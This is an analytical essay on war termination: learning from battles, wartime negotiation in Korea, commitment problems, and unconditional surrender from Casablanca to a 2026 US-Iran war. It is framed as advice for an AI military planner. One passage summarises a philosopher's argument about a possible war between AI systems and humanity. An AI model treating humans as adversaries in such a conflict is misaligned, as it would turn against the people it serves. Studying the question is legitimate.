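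A secret about B's military strength is different because that strength also determines what fighting is worth to A. Fearon and Jin compare this to the sale of a used car, whose owner knows faults that the buyer cannot see. If B accepts a low offer, it reveals that it is weak, and A may regret the deal and go back to war for more. A weak B therefore has reason to refuse, and A has little reason to make a serious offer. The two sides can fight for a long time over incompatible demands, until A has learned enough from the fighting to make an offer that B is sure to accept.

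How quickly fighting reveals an enemy's strength depends on how differently strong and weak enemies perform. In one of Fearon and Jin's cases, a government has some chance of crushing a weak rebel group in each period and no chance of crushing a strong one. Suppose that chance is 5 percent a month and the government initially thinks the rebels are equally likely to be weak or strong. If the rebels survive a year, the government is 65 percent sure that they are strong, and they must survive almost five years before it is 95 percent sure. If weak groups survived as often as strong ones, the government would learn nothing from the rebels' survival.

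Fighting barely reveals some kinds of private information. *Slow to Learn* (Spaniel 2018) considers a state that does not know how much its enemy wants to conquer it. An enemy that wants a border strip and one that wants the whole country may win equally often. In this model, the expected convergence fails because the enemy's actions never fully reveal its type. Spaniel's example is the period between September 11, 2001 and the invasion of Afghanistan, when the United States sought a settlement that would have left the Taliban in power. The talks failed, and according to Spaniel, communication alone could not resolve the Taliban's uncertainty.

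Agreement about the odds also does not guarantee peace, because one side may distrust the other's promises. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) shows that costly fighting can occur even when both states know everything relevant.

### Evidence from past wars

Scholars disagree about how closely bargaining follows events on the battlefield. Slantchev cites Paul Pillar's 1983 study of wartime negotiations, which found that offers depended heavily on dramatic battlefield events and that the two sides' positions converged even without decisive engagements. Fearon and Jin draw on later work, including Dan Reiter's 2009 case studies, to describe nearly the opposite pattern, in which battles hardly change war aims and then the two sides suddenly turn to serious talks.

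Both accounts may be accurate, because a government's public demands can differ from its reservation point, the worst terms it would accept. It can lower its private estimate of its prospects after every defeat and still repeat its old demands because it fears that a concession would look weak. How long demands stay fixed is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone is learning. A planner that tracked only the enemy's announced terms would detect no change until the last moment.

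Fearon gives an argument for the learning account in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*. Most interstate wars end in negotiated settlements, as do perhaps a third of civil wars. If distrust were the only obstacle to peace, wars would end only when one side was beaten or when something, such as outside intervention, made agreements enforceable.

Very unequal wars are harder to explain. Ramos-Mercado finds in *Reasons for Peace* that in 25 percent of wars one combatant faced an enemy with ten times its military capacity. (Elsewhere the same paper gives 35 percent, falling to 23 percent after 1914.) Argentina surely knew in 1982 that Britain was the stronger power. Ramos-Mercado suggests that the real uncertainty is whether the enemy will ever compromise. In this model, motives such as vengeance make a few combatants obstinate, and others imitate them. The longer a side suffers without yielding,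 the more convincing its obstinacy becomes.

The objection weakens the simplest version of the theory, in which both sides expect to win. It is less of a problem for Slantchev's version, where the weaker state only needs its opponent to overrate it, or for Fearon and Jin's, where the government doubts it can finish off rebels who could never take the capital. Total military capacity is a rough guide to whether the opponent overrates the weaker state or whether the government can finish off the rebels.

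Ramos-Mercado also uses day-by-day data on wars since the 1820s. Days on which the combatants negotiated during a pause in major battles were followed by more fighting overall. This may be because pauses cut off the evidence that brings the combatants' expectations closer together. But governments may also pause and talk most often in the wars that are hardest to end. Ramos-Mercado tries to rule this out by using changes in resources, such as population, that the combatants cannot directly control. The estimated effect keeps the same direction but becomes orders of magnitude larger, which is a reason for caution. The model behind the test also concerns obstinacy, so the result provides little evidence about whether governments learn from battles who is stronger.

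### Noise, disagreement and bluff

Even a planner that applies Bayes' rule correctly will sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from the fighting. In the worked example, a weak enemy wins the first two battles 9 percent of the time. Of the wars that open with two defeats for A, one in five is against a weak enemy, and in those wars A will settle for less than it could have won.

The probabilities assigned to each battle matter even more. If A's true chances of winning were 0.5 against a strong enemy and 0.6 against a weak one, two defeats would raise the chance that B is strong to only 61 percent, not the 80 percent the planner calculated. The rule also assumes that the battles are independent evidence. If one storm caused both defeats, A should count them as closer to one defeat than two.

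The two sides may also interpret the same battle differently. In Alastair Smith and Allan Stam's 2001 model, the sides start with different beliefs about the eventual outcome, and these beliefs converge as both sides watch the battlefield. Slantchev objects that these players ignore what they could learn from each other's offers. Convergence also depends on the sides agreeing about what a battle shows. If A's generals blame the weather for every defeat, they are in effect treating defeat as equally likely against a strong enemy and a weak one, and their estimate of the enemy's strength will never change. A's government could guard against this by making staff record, before each battle, how likely each result would be against each type of enemy, so that they could not reinterpret a defeat afterward.

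Each side also gains by appearing stronger than it is. Fighting remains useful, though it gives less precise information than negotiation, because a weak state can easily make the same demands as a strong one but cannot keep winning battles like one. If half of all weak enemies would refuse A's low offer as a bluff, a refusal would raise the chance that B is strong from one half to two thirds, as much as one defeat does. Slantchev thinks that governments often avoid talks during a war because their behaviour in them would reveal too much, although the two sides in Korea negotiated for two years while fighting.

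### What AI changes

Better prediction could replace some battles. Suppose an AI planner finds a pattern in satellite images that is twice as common when an army is strong as when it is weak. A would learn as much from this pattern as from losing a battle. If the planner had judged the pattern correctly, the chance that B is strong would rise to two thirds in the example, and A would offer 45 before anyone had fought.

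The benefit is less certain if only A has the planner. Suppose the planner establishes that B is weak, and A cuts its offer from 38 to 20. B does not know what A has found out, so it may take the new offer for a bluff and refuse, hoping for 38. A could publish its evidence, but B would then learn how to hide the pattern that revealed its weakness. If A keeps the evidence secret, its better forecast would be one more piece of private information that makes a settlement harder to reach.

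AI could also make armies harder to judge. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers a different kind of conflict, a war between AI systems and humanity, and argues that the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win. An AI system's test scores do not translate into a chance of victory. The systems are opaque, may act in surprising ways outside their training conditions, and have no record of past wars from which anyone could estimate their strength. Since nobody has a good baseline estimate, bluffing may also work better than usual.

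Much of this seems to apply when both sides are states and one relies on AI, though Goldstein does not make that argument. A rival can count tanks but can't easily tell how well software directs them. Other parts of the case do not carry over, such as Goldstein's expectation that people will refuse to see AI systems as agents they could bargain with.

Goldstein also considers the objection that when an outcome is hard to predict, both sides may be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Two governments that each give A a 50 percent chance of winning can settle, however little they know. Opacity makes settling harder when one side knows more than the other, or when they reason differently from the same facts. Goldstein expects this second problem between humans and AIs, which may analyse data differently, and proposes building AI systems that analyse information as people do. Two states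 whose planners learned from different data might have a similar problem, because the planners could draw different conclusions from the same battle.

Fighting would not necessarily expose a hidden AI capability. If B keeps a cyber weapon in reserve, the weapon doesn't affect A's chance of winning this month's battles, so A can't learn about it from the results. Software can also change during a war. Slantchev notes that wartime innovation can prolong a war or shorten it, depending on which side becomes stronger. A new gun takes time to reach the front, but B could update its forces' software overnight. A's two defeats would then be evidence about a version B no longer uses, and A might not know about the update.

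## Negotiating while fighting in Korea, 1951 to 1953

Governments at war can learn about each other by talking as well as fighting, but the talks may also change how the war goes. In Korea, the United Nations Command (UNC), the American-led force fighting for South Korea, met North Korean and Chinese delegates 713 times over two years before the two sides signed an armistice. An AI planner whose enemy offers to talk has to judge whether the enemy wants a settlement or is only trying to gain time.

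### Two uses of talks

In *Words of War*, the political scientist Eric Min (2025) calls these two uses sincere and insincere negotiation. He defines wartime negotiation as communication in which the belligerents' official representatives, directly or through a mediator, make explicit proposals with the "ostensible" aim of reaching agreement. Because the aim need only be ostensible, the definition includes talks in which a side has no wish to agree. It excludes troop movements meant as a signal.

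Sincere talks can fail, because sincerity depends on intentions. In July 1919, five months into their war, Polish and Soviet delegates reached no settlement but planned to meet again in secret, under cover of Red Cross prisoner exchanges. Thirteen months later, while their armies fought for Warsaw, the two governments met in Minsk, and each made demands it expected the other to refuse.

A government that does not want a settlement can use talks to regroup its army or to shift blame. In October 2022 Ukraine refused Russia's call for talks and a ceasefire because it suspected Russia wanted time to conscript and resupply, and Min reports that Russian sources later confirmed this. In 1948 Israel helped draft a UN resolution that called for a pullback and a negotiated peace. It expected the Arab states to reject the resolution and take the blame, and they did. Stalling can also fail, as it did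 for Greece in 1974, when drawn-out talks did not stop the Turkish advance in Cyprus.

Min departs from many bargaining models mainly by arguing that talks can change a side's continuation value. Those models assume that if talks fail, the war resumes exactly where it left off. Min argues that a side may raise its continuation value by stalling, but that merely offering to talk may lower it, because the enemy may take the offer as a sign of weakness and fight harder.

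### When talks start and when they end wars

Min expects outside pressure to produce more talks, both sincere and insincere, since a government that yields to a mediator looks less weak than one that asks for terms. He expects a one-sided run of battles to make talks more sincere, because by then the loser is visibly weak and has few reserves left to mobilise during a pause.

Min tested this on 92 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. He divided them at 1945 because the United Nations and other postwar institutions made it easier to press governments to negotiate.

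| | Before 1945 | After 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Days of war with negotiations | 11% | 28% |
| Rounds of talks that third parties brought about | 27 of 116 | 49 of 73 |
| Change in the rate at which talks start, per step on Min's index of one-sided fighting | +15% | No clear effect |
| Change in the rate at which talks produce a settlement, per step | +27% | +122% |

The index covers the previous sixty days of fighting. The last figure is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 18 to 316 percent.

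According to Min, only 49 of the 189 rounds of talks ended a war, although another tally in the book gives 52. Some of these rounds merely recorded a defeat, such as the one-day talks on Argentina's surrender in the Falklands in 1982.

Talks that the belligerents arranged themselves raised the odds of the war ending by a factor of about 12, and talks that third parties arranged raised them by a factor of about 3. Min attributes the gap to outside pressure, which gets governments to negotiate before they want peace. He also finds that half of 151 diplomatic interventions after 1945 came in the first third of a war, before anyone could have known it would be long, which is evidence against the explanation that mediators choose the hardest wars. Governments may also arrange their own talks mainly when they are already close to a deal. In that case, who arranged the talks would reflect the governments'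 readiness to settle rather than cause the war to end, though it would still help a planner judge an offer.

### From Kaesong to the armistice

In December 1950, with UNC forces in retreat, the American officials George Kennan and Dean Acheson argued against proposing a ceasefire. They thought Communist leaders would see it as "a bid for peace by us on whatever terms we can get". Stalin also opposed talks, because he thought they would give the UNC time. By June 1951 the front had settled near the thirty-eighth parallel, the prewar boundary, and both sides had privately given up on total victory. Mao still wanted the UNC to ask first. A Soviet diplomat, Jacob Malik, solved this problem by suggesting an armistice in a radio broadcast, which let each side respond to someone else's idea.

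Talks opened on July 10, 1951 at Kaesong, behind Communist lines. The delegates spent the first two weeks arguing over the agenda and then turned to the demarcation line. The Communists wanted the thirty-eighth parallel, and the UNC wanted the line its troops held, slightly farther north. On August 23 the Communist delegation suspended the talks, accusing the UNC of flying over the neutral zone. Min calls this accusation erroneous. The talks resumed on October 25 at nearby Panmunjom, after two months of UNC offensives.

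By late November the Communists had dropped their demand for a demarcation line at the 38th parallel. In return, the UNC offered to fix the line at the current front if the delegates settled everything else within thirty days. The delegates missed the deadline, and Communist forces used the month to reinforce their positions and resupply.

The front hardly moved after that, but nearly half of the UNC's fifty deadliest days came after the talks began, as did half of China's casualties.

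The talks turned next to supervision of the ceasefire. In February 1952 the Communists proposed the Soviet Union as one of the neutral supervising countries, although Soviet pilots were secretly fighting on their side and the Truman administration knew it.

The longest dispute concerned prisoners. Many of the UNC's captives were Chinese Nationalists whom the Communists had coerced into their army, or South Koreans whom North Korea had forced to serve. The UNC argued that these men would face grave consequences if returned, and it insisted on voluntary repatriation. The Communists cited the 1949 Geneva Convention, which required the return of prisoners when hostilities ended. On April 28, 1952, the UNC made what it called a "final and irrevocable" offer to return only some of its prisoners. The Communists refused, and on October 8 the UNC broke off the talks.

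Stalin died in March 1953. The two sides exchanged some sick and wounded prisoners in April and resumed formal talks on April 26. On May 25 the UNC made some concessions but still refused to return every prisoner, and the Communists accepted on June 4. Both sides signed the armistice on July 27, and it remains in force.

### What the transcripts show

UNC stenographers recorded every session, producing about 7,000 pages. Min classified 800 passages by hand, as sincere if they dealt only with concrete agenda items and as insincere if they showed open hostility or obstinacy. Software trained on the word counts in those passages then classified the rest. It rated 61 percent of 13,526 statements as sincere.

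He compared the statements with the UNC's daily military reports. The table gives the model's estimate of the chance that a UNC statement in a full session was sincere, at the lowest and highest levels of recent fighting.

| | Few casualties | Many casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Little movement at the front | 38% | 54% |
| Much movement at the front | 55% | 70% |

The UNC delegation became more businesslike after its side lost ground, whereas the Communist delegation did so after more of its side's soldiers were captured. Neither moved steadily towards agreement, and both followed spells of serious discussion with months of abuse.

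These results do not fully test the theory. Min's measure of movement appears to count the UNC's gains and losses together, so it shows that the front was moving but not whether one side was winning. Tone is also an imperfect guide to intentions, since a delegate can be furious and still want a deal, or can stall politely. The wording of the proposal to make the Soviet Union a neutral supervisor could pass as sincere. The ruse showed up in the data only through the quarrel that followed, when the share of insincere statements about the neutral countries rose from 59 to 81 percent.

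### Why it took two years

The prisoner dispute explains much of the delay. From May 1952 on, it was the only unsettled item, and 22 of the 24 most hostile days of talks dealt with it. Truman opposed forced repatriation on moral as well as strategic grounds. But the dispute cannot explain the first months of deadlock. Nor can it explain why the Communists eventually accepted voluntary repatriation after rejecting it for more than a year, so something else must have changed their minds.

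The fear of looking weak is well documented for the months before the talks, when both sides considered negotiating but held back, and less so after the talks began. Min thinks the Communists suspended the talks in August 1951 partly to counter press reports that they were anxious and backing down. The UNC's public "final" offer probably also made it harder for Washington to back down, though his account doesn't show how much that mattered.

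The evidence for Stalin's influence is better. Until his death he urged the Communist delegation to bargain stiffly, because a longer war would wear down American resolve, strain Washington's alliances and let the Soviets spy on the US military. China and North Korea bore most of the burden. In November 1951 Mao observed that the war was taking almost a third of China's budget, which he thought unsustainable. After Stalin died, the Soviet Council of Ministers called on both allies to announce an interest in ending the deadlock. An analyst who considered only the war's burden on China and North Korea would have expected an earlier peace. Two senior American officials, Omar Bradley and Charles Bohlen, also concluded in late 1951 that the UNC was doing well and had no urgent need for an agreement, though it should keep talking to placate its allies.

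The case that American nuclear threats produced the Communist concession is weaker. As a candidate in 1952, Dwight Eisenhower had openly raised the possibility of using atomic weapons in Korea, and some historians think his inauguration in January 1953 helped to revive the talks. Min's account contains no document that ties the concession to such a threat. His statistics cannot settle the matter either. Statements became more sincere after Stalin's death, but Eisenhower was president throughout that period, and the delegates made only 143 statements between the inauguration and the death. Across wars since 1945, talks tend to last longer when a belligerent has nuclear weapons, but this does not show that a threat produces a settlement.

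Min adds that a static front gave neither side much new leverage or reason to concede. This challenges the political scientist William Zartman's ripeness theory, which emphasises a painful stalemate and a perceived way out in explaining when belligerents negotiate. Korea is the theory's textbook case. The stalemate helps explain why the talks opened, but it lasted two more years without ending the war.

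### Telling an offer from a ruse

A planner that assumes every offer is sincere will give its enemy time to rearm, but it can never settle if it assumes every offer is a ruse. Chinese and Soviet sources show that China entered the 1951 talks intending to stall while it strengthened its positions. A planner that correctly detected this motive and walked out would have missed the agreement on the demarcation line, reached less than five months after the talks began.

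Suppose A expects 50 from fighting on and 60 from a settlement with a sincere B. If A halts its attacks for talks and B is stalling, B regroups and A's prospects fall to 45. A should halt only if the chance that B is sincere exceeds one third. If A used the share of rounds that ended a war in Min's data, about 26 percent, it would refuse:

0.26 × 60 + 0.74 × 45 = 48.9

That share is a rough proxy, since sincere talks can fail. But suppose A keeps fighting while it talks, so that stalling by B lowers A's payoff by only 1. Talks are then worth 0.26 × 60 + 0.74 × 49 = 51.9, and A should accept. The planner therefore needs to decide separately whether to talk and whether to pause the fighting, and pausing requires much stronger evidence.

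That evidence should come from actions that would hurt a stalling enemy much more than a sincere one. An enemy that lets inspectors count the troops and supplies reaching the front gives up much of what it could gain from a pause. If 80 percent of sincere enemies would accept such inspection but only 20 percent of stalling ones would, acceptance raises the chance that B is sincere from 26 to 58 percent, enough for A to halt. If 60 percent of stalling enemies would accept, perhaps because they had found ways to hide supplies, the chance would be only 32 percent and A should keep fighting.

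The details of inspection matter more than promises to allow it. On February 14, 1952, Communist staff officers argued that the text should say inspectors "shall" inspect, while the UNC draft said only that they had the right to. Two days later, the Communist side nominated the Soviet Union as one of the supervisors.

Privacy is another useful sign of sincerity, since a government that wants to shift blame needs an audience. In Korea, 59 percent of Communist statements in staff officers' meetings were sincere, compared with 36 percent in full sessions. However, a government can stall for military advantage just as well in private.

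The wording of statements is probably the easiest signal to fake. A language model could rate each day's transcript much as Min's software did, but an enemy that knew about the rating could have its delegates stay polite while they stalled.

### Attacking during talks

Both sides in Korea believed that attacks improved their terms. The best example is from the autumn of 1951, when UNC offensives inflicted heavy losses and the Communists returned to the table. Within about a month, they dropped their demand for a truce line at the thirty-eighth parallel. By contrast, Matthew Ridgway, the UNC commander, had ordered no major offensives during the first weeks of talks, and both sides used the lull to rearm. Min therefore advises mediators to be very cautious about promoting a ceasefire alongside negotiations.

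It is much less clear that attacks work in general. UNC casualties surged again after the talks broke down in October 1952, but formal talks did not resume for more than six months, after Stalin had died. Min's statistics link harder fighting to more businesslike statements. A planner that relied on this correlation would recommend an attack before every session, even though the statistics do not measure whether the attacker got better terms.

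Attacks did not necessarily end the talks. In mid-July 1953 the Communists launched a last offensive, partly to punish South Korea's president for releasing about 25,000 prisoners in protest at the coming armistice. Both sides still signed the armistice two weeks later. It probably helped that they had agreed from the start that fighting would continue outside the neutral zones. The talks did break down in August 1951 over an alleged flight across the neutral zone, a far smaller act than the offensives that followed. A planner that recommends attacks during negotiations should therefore treat any agreed limits, such as a neutral zone around the conference site, as hard constraints.

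## Settlements that cannot be trusted and the demand for unconditional surrender

Even an enemy that negotiates sincerely may break the settlement a few years later, once it has grown stronger. This is the commitment problem, and it makes a settlement worth less than its terms. Suppose B offers A 60 when A can expect 50 from fighting on. If there is a 40 percent chance that B will rearm and attack again, and A could then expect only 30, the offer is worth:

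0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48

Suppose a settlement is worth 60 to side A if the other side honors it and 30 if the other side breaches it, while fighting on is worth 50. A planner that compared only 60 with 50 would sign, but A should refuse whenever the chance of a breach is above one in three. An outside guarantee that cut that chance to 20 percent would raise the expected value of the same terms to 54, so A should sign.

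The risk of a breach depends on B's incentives as well as its honesty. A rising state may sincerely promise restraint, but *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the promise is worthless once power has shifted.

### How large a shift in power leads to war

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that two states that know everything about each other will fight if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus. This surplus is the total they have to divide minus the sum of what each could secure by fighting.

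Suppose the province yields 100 a year and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, so it can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 a year from fighting and B can expect 32. The surplus is 20. Next year B's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.7, so B could then expect 56. Its gain of 24 is larger than the surplus.

From next year, B will accept nothing below 56, which leaves A at most 44 a year. B could hand over the whole 100 this year as compensation. That would give A 52 more than fighting would this year but 4 less in every later year, so A would come out behind after 13 more years. If A values the distant future enough, it attacks. The threshold is a shift of 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the yield, and 50 points if it would destroy a third.

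Powell finds the same mechanism in two other situations. In the first, a state that holds back from attacking lets its enemy strike first, which matters if the first strike is worth enough. In the second, a concession shifts power because it includes a mountain pass or a river line. The weaker side keeps conceding and nobody fights when each piece of land changes the odds only slightly, but a single piece that changes them a great deal can lead to war. In both situations, the threshold is again 25 points if war destroys a fifth of the value, so a planner should check how much each transfer in a draft settlement would change the odds.

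When a side cannot trust its enemy, learning more about that enemy can make war more likely. Powell points to Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

### Why peace is possible only at some points

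Of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991, 67 ended short of total military victory, according to *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007). Such endings are puzzling if distrust caused the war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that the war's destruction can itself make peace safe.

In their model, each battle uses up resources and may cause one side to collapse, leaving the other with everything that remains. If one side attacks after the other has stopped fighting, only the victim can collapse. Both sides therefore have an incentive to launch a surprise attack during any ceasefire. Neither can deter the other by threatening a long war, because after an attack both would want to settle as soon as possible. A ceasefire holds only if an attack would lead to enough unavoidable fighting to make attacking worse than keeping the ceasefire.

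In a simplified version with two equal sides, each battle destroys 20 in total, and a surprise attack has a 20 percent chance of making the victim collapse.

| Total left to divide | Each side's half in a peace | Value of a surprise attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 85 | 90 | Fighting |
| 150 | 75 | 70 | Peace |
| 130 | 65 | 66 | Fighting |
| 110 | 55 | 54 | Peace |

A surprise attack at 170 leaves 150, and the attacker has a 20 percent chance of taking all of it. Otherwise the two sides make peace and take 75 each, so the attack is worth 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 75 = 90. The same attack at 150 would leave 130, where neither side can trust a ceasefire. A second battle would then have to follow, so the attack is worth only 70.

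If the two sides miss the opportunity at 150, perhaps because ministers are slow to answer, they will have no safe ceasefire until two more battles have destroyed another 40. Leventoğlu and Slantchev find that losses can mount until each side is worse off than if it had conceded everything at the start.

The model assumes that both sides know every number, so no real planner could locate these opportunities so precisely. But a termination condition can still include the model's basic question of what each side could gain by attacking the day after a ceasefire.

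In an earlier version of the paper, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) also show that a large enough prize leads to total war, in which the two sides fight until one collapses. When one side has the resources for only one more battle, peace is impossible if its opponent's chance of finishing it off, multiplied by what is left of the prize, exceeds the cost of that battle. A side close to collapse may therefore badly want terms that its opponent has little reason to grant.

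### Evidence from long wars

Dan Reiter's *How Wars End* (2009) looks for these fears in historical decisions. Britain refused to explore terms with Germany in 1940, when its military prospects were terrible, and Reiter attributes this largely to the belief that Hitler would not keep an agreement. In Korea, the United States expanded its aims in the autumn of 1950 from restoring the border to eliminating the North Korean state, which would have removed the threat of another invasion. It gave up that aim after China intervened and achieving it came to require greater sacrifices. A government that distrusts its enemy may therefore seek total victory, but settle for less if victory requires too much sacrifice.

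In *Logics of War* (2013), Alex Weisiger uses case studies and statistics on interstate wars since the early nineteenth century to show that wars driven by commitment problems tend to be longer and deadlier than those driven by overconfidence. He also distinguishes fear of an enemy's growing power from the belief that the enemy is aggressive by nature. If a government attacks because it fears decline, the victim may conclude that this government will always attack and that only removing it will bring peace. In the 1860s, Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay agreed to fight until they had overthrown Paraguay's ruler, Francisco Solano López. The war lasted more than five years and killed a large part of Paraguay's population.

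Long wars may produce some of this distrust as well as result from it. Governments that have lost many soldiers have reason to say the enemy cannot keep its word, because this justifies the losses and the demand for further sacrifice. This objection applies less to Reiter's evidence about Britain, because Britain made its decision within the first year of the war.

### Casablanca and the defeat of Germany

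Unconditional surrender is the most extreme answer to a commitment problem. The winner doesn't need to trust the loser's promises, because it can disarm the loser and choose its government.

President Franklin Roosevelt announced the demand for the unconditional surrender of Germany, Italy and Japan on January 24, 1943, at a press conference with Winston Churchill in Casablanca. He said it meant destroying those countries' philosophies of conquest, not their populations. The Allies had two strong reasons for the demand. They wanted to avoid a repeat of 1918, when Germany stopped fighting before the Allies invaded it and nationalists later claimed that politicians had betrayed an undefeated army. They also wanted to reassure Stalin, who feared that his allies would make a separate peace with Germany.

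In *Strategic Surrender* (1958), Paul Kecskemeti, a sociologist at the RAND Corporation, argued that even a surrender is an exchange. A side that can no longer win can usually still inflict further losses on its enemy, and it gives up this ability in return for something. Suppose A is certain to defeat B but expects to lose 30 units of value in doing so. A would gain from any settlement that left B with less than 30. If A insists on leaving B nothing, B's only reason to surrender is to avoid its own further losses, and its leaders may not care much about those if they expect to be hanged.

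Critics of the Casablanca demand make this case about Germany. They argue that the demand helped Nazi propagandists present defeat as annihilation and gave Hitler's domestic opponents nothing to offer their fellow officers. Defenders reply that Hitler would never have surrendered on any terms the Allies could accept, because the Allies needed the Nazi regime gone and the regime controlled the decision to surrender. On this view, the bargaining range was already empty and the demand did not change that. German officers did try to kill Hitler in July 1944 without any promise from the Allies, but nobody can know whether more would have joined them if the Allies had offered terms.

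Italy provides clearer evidence that the demand delayed surrender. The king dismissed Mussolini on July 25, 1943, but the new government did not sign an armistice until September 3. German divisions moved into the country during those weeks, and the fighting there lasted until May 1945. The new government's hesitation and its fear of the Germans also contributed to the delay. The Allies did not apply the demand literally, since they left the king on his throne and dealt with his ministers.

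### Japan and the emperor

The Potsdam Declaration of July 26, 1945 called for the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and did not mention the emperor. Within two weeks the United States had dropped two atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had invaded Manchuria. Leventoğlu and Slantchev credit this combination with ending the war in the Pacific. On August 10 Japan accepted the declaration, on the understanding that it did not prejudice the emperor's prerogatives as sovereign.

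Washington neither accepted nor rejected this condition. It replied that the emperor's authority would be subject to the Allied supreme commander, and that the Japanese people would eventually choose their form of government. Japan accepted on August 14. Hirohito kept his throne until he died in 1989.

An earlier promise about the emperor might have ended the war sooner, but this is far from certain. On August 9, after the first atomic bomb and the Soviet attack, Japan's six most senior leaders were still evenly split. Three would settle for a guarantee of the imperial house, while the other three also wanted Japan to disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals, and limit or avoid an occupation. The emperor had to break the tie. Before August, a guarantee would probably have satisfied only part of the leadership.

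The exchange between August 10 and 14 is the important one for a planner. American officials were willing to accept a settlement that kept a powerless emperor, although their public demand did not allow for one. Because the Japanese message contained a condition, a planner that encoded the demand as a hard constraint would have rejected it and recommended an invasion.

### The demand on Iran

On March 6, 2026, a week into the war with Iran, President Donald Trump wrote that there would be "no deal" except unconditional surrender, after which Iran would need acceptable new leaders. He told Axios the same day that Iran might announce its surrender, but that surrender could also mean Iran "can't fight any longer". AFP's *Trump says only 'unconditional surrender' of Iran will end war* (2026) reports that his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Iran would essentially have surrendered, "whether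 they say it themselves or not", once the operation's goals were met and Trump determined that Iran no longer posed a threat.

The speaker of Iran's parliament replied that Trump would not dictate terms to the nation. Danny Citrinowicz, an Israeli analyst quoted by Axios, reasoned that if the demand was official policy and the regime would not surrender, the campaign would have to continue until the regime collapsed.

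Washington was offering terms within weeks. On March 23, Trump postponed strikes on Iran's energy infrastructure for five days, citing productive conversations. The Arms Control Association describes later reports of a 15-point ceasefire plan. The plan reportedly required Iran to dismantle its nuclear facilities and give up its highly enriched uranium. Iran rejected it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

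On April 7 the two governments agreed to a two-week ceasefire. Trump called it a "total and complete victory" (Kemp, 2026, *Trump to AFP*), while Tehran claimed victory too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged that Trump's central war aims remained unmet. The next day Trump wrote that the United States had "determined" that Iran had undergone regime change (quoted in Caldwell, 2026, *Trump Bullish on Iran Deal, but Uncertainty Remains*). Israeli strikes had killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son had succeeded him and the Islamic Republic remained in power.

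After a first round of talks failed, the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports on April 13. On May 1 the White House asserted that hostilities "have terminated", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Iran Ceasefire and Negotiations*, but the blockade continued.

### The June memorandum and its collapse

On June 17 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-point memorandum that declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations. Its terms were far from a surrender. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) lists them:

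- The United States would end the blockade and allow Iranian oil exports at once. Sanctions would end, and a $300 billion reconstruction plan would follow, as part of a final deal.
- Iran would use its "best efforts" to provide safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz, without charge for 60 days.
- Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons, and left the future of enrichment to further talks.
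- The two sides would negotiate the final deal within 60 days.

Before and soon after the war began, Trump demanded "total surrender" and the full dismantlement of Iran's nuclear programme, according to Axios' *Trump settles for Iran deal that falls short of his promises* (2026). The memorandum provided for endorsement by the UN Security Council, according to The Week's *‘End of war’* (2026). But a resolution would not by itself put anyone in the strait to protect ships, and Israel, a party to the war, said the deal did not bind it.

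The peace lasted nine days. Tankers began using a southern route close to Omani waters, and Iran attacked commercial vessels. The United States struck Iran on June 26, then revoked the oil licence and launched much larger strikes on July 7. Trump declared the memorandum "over" on July 8, and the United States restored the blockade on July 14.

Each government blames the other. Trump later said Washington had learned from the negotiations that the Iranians "can't be trusted", according to World Israel News' *Trump* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in an interview that the United States had violated a key provision, according to *Araghchi*, from Al-Ahed News, an outlet aligned with Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah.

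Powell's third situation, in which the disputed object is itself a source of power, seems to fit the strait well. Iran's ability to close it was its best remaining leverage, and every tanker that passed safely along the Omani route reduced that leverage before the final deal existed. Iran would also have found it hard to regain what it gave up, whereas Washington restored its blockade within weeks. But vague drafting could explain the collapse just as well. The phrase "best efforts" did not specify which routes ships could use or who decided, so each side may have believed the other broke the agreement first.

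Iran later offered a plan that addresses part of the problem. Araghchi said that a seven-day sequence of steps had been cut to two days, and that Iran would accept two hours. The United States would first end hostilities, lift the blockade and oil sanctions, and release frozen assets, and Iran would then reopen the strait. A shorter sequence gives each side less time to accept a concession and then abandon the deal. But the United States would still have to act first, and talks about the nuclear programme would come afterwards.

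None of this has ended the war. The deadline for a final deal passed on August 17, and the two sides traded strikes again in September. On November 12 Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal, although Croucher (2026), in *Trump says no Iran deal*, warns that such statements do not hold for long. The Korea Times' *Trump says US is not looking for an agreement with Iran* (2026) reports that on December 1 he said he was not looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form" and wanted a long-term end to the war. India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran* reports that talks had stalled, the blockade remained in place and clashes at sea continued.

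### The case for demanding surrender

The demand for unconditional surrender addresses a real problem, since the memorandum failed within days and a pause gives Iran time to rebuild. The Congressional Research Service cites a September report that Iran had restarted missile production underground, and an analysis concluding that it might restore its drone numbers within months. Powell argues that a state may rationally prefer war to a peace that requires it to deter the enemy forever. For example, if A must spend 3 a year to deter B, it will spend 60 over twenty years of peace, which is more than it would spend on a war that removed the threat at a cost of 40.

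The results in Germany and Japan also support demanding unconditional surrender. Neither country attacked its former enemies again, and nobody could revive the story of an undefeated army. The occupations and the Cold War alliances that followed explain much of this, but a negotiated peace with the old governments might have prevented the occupations.

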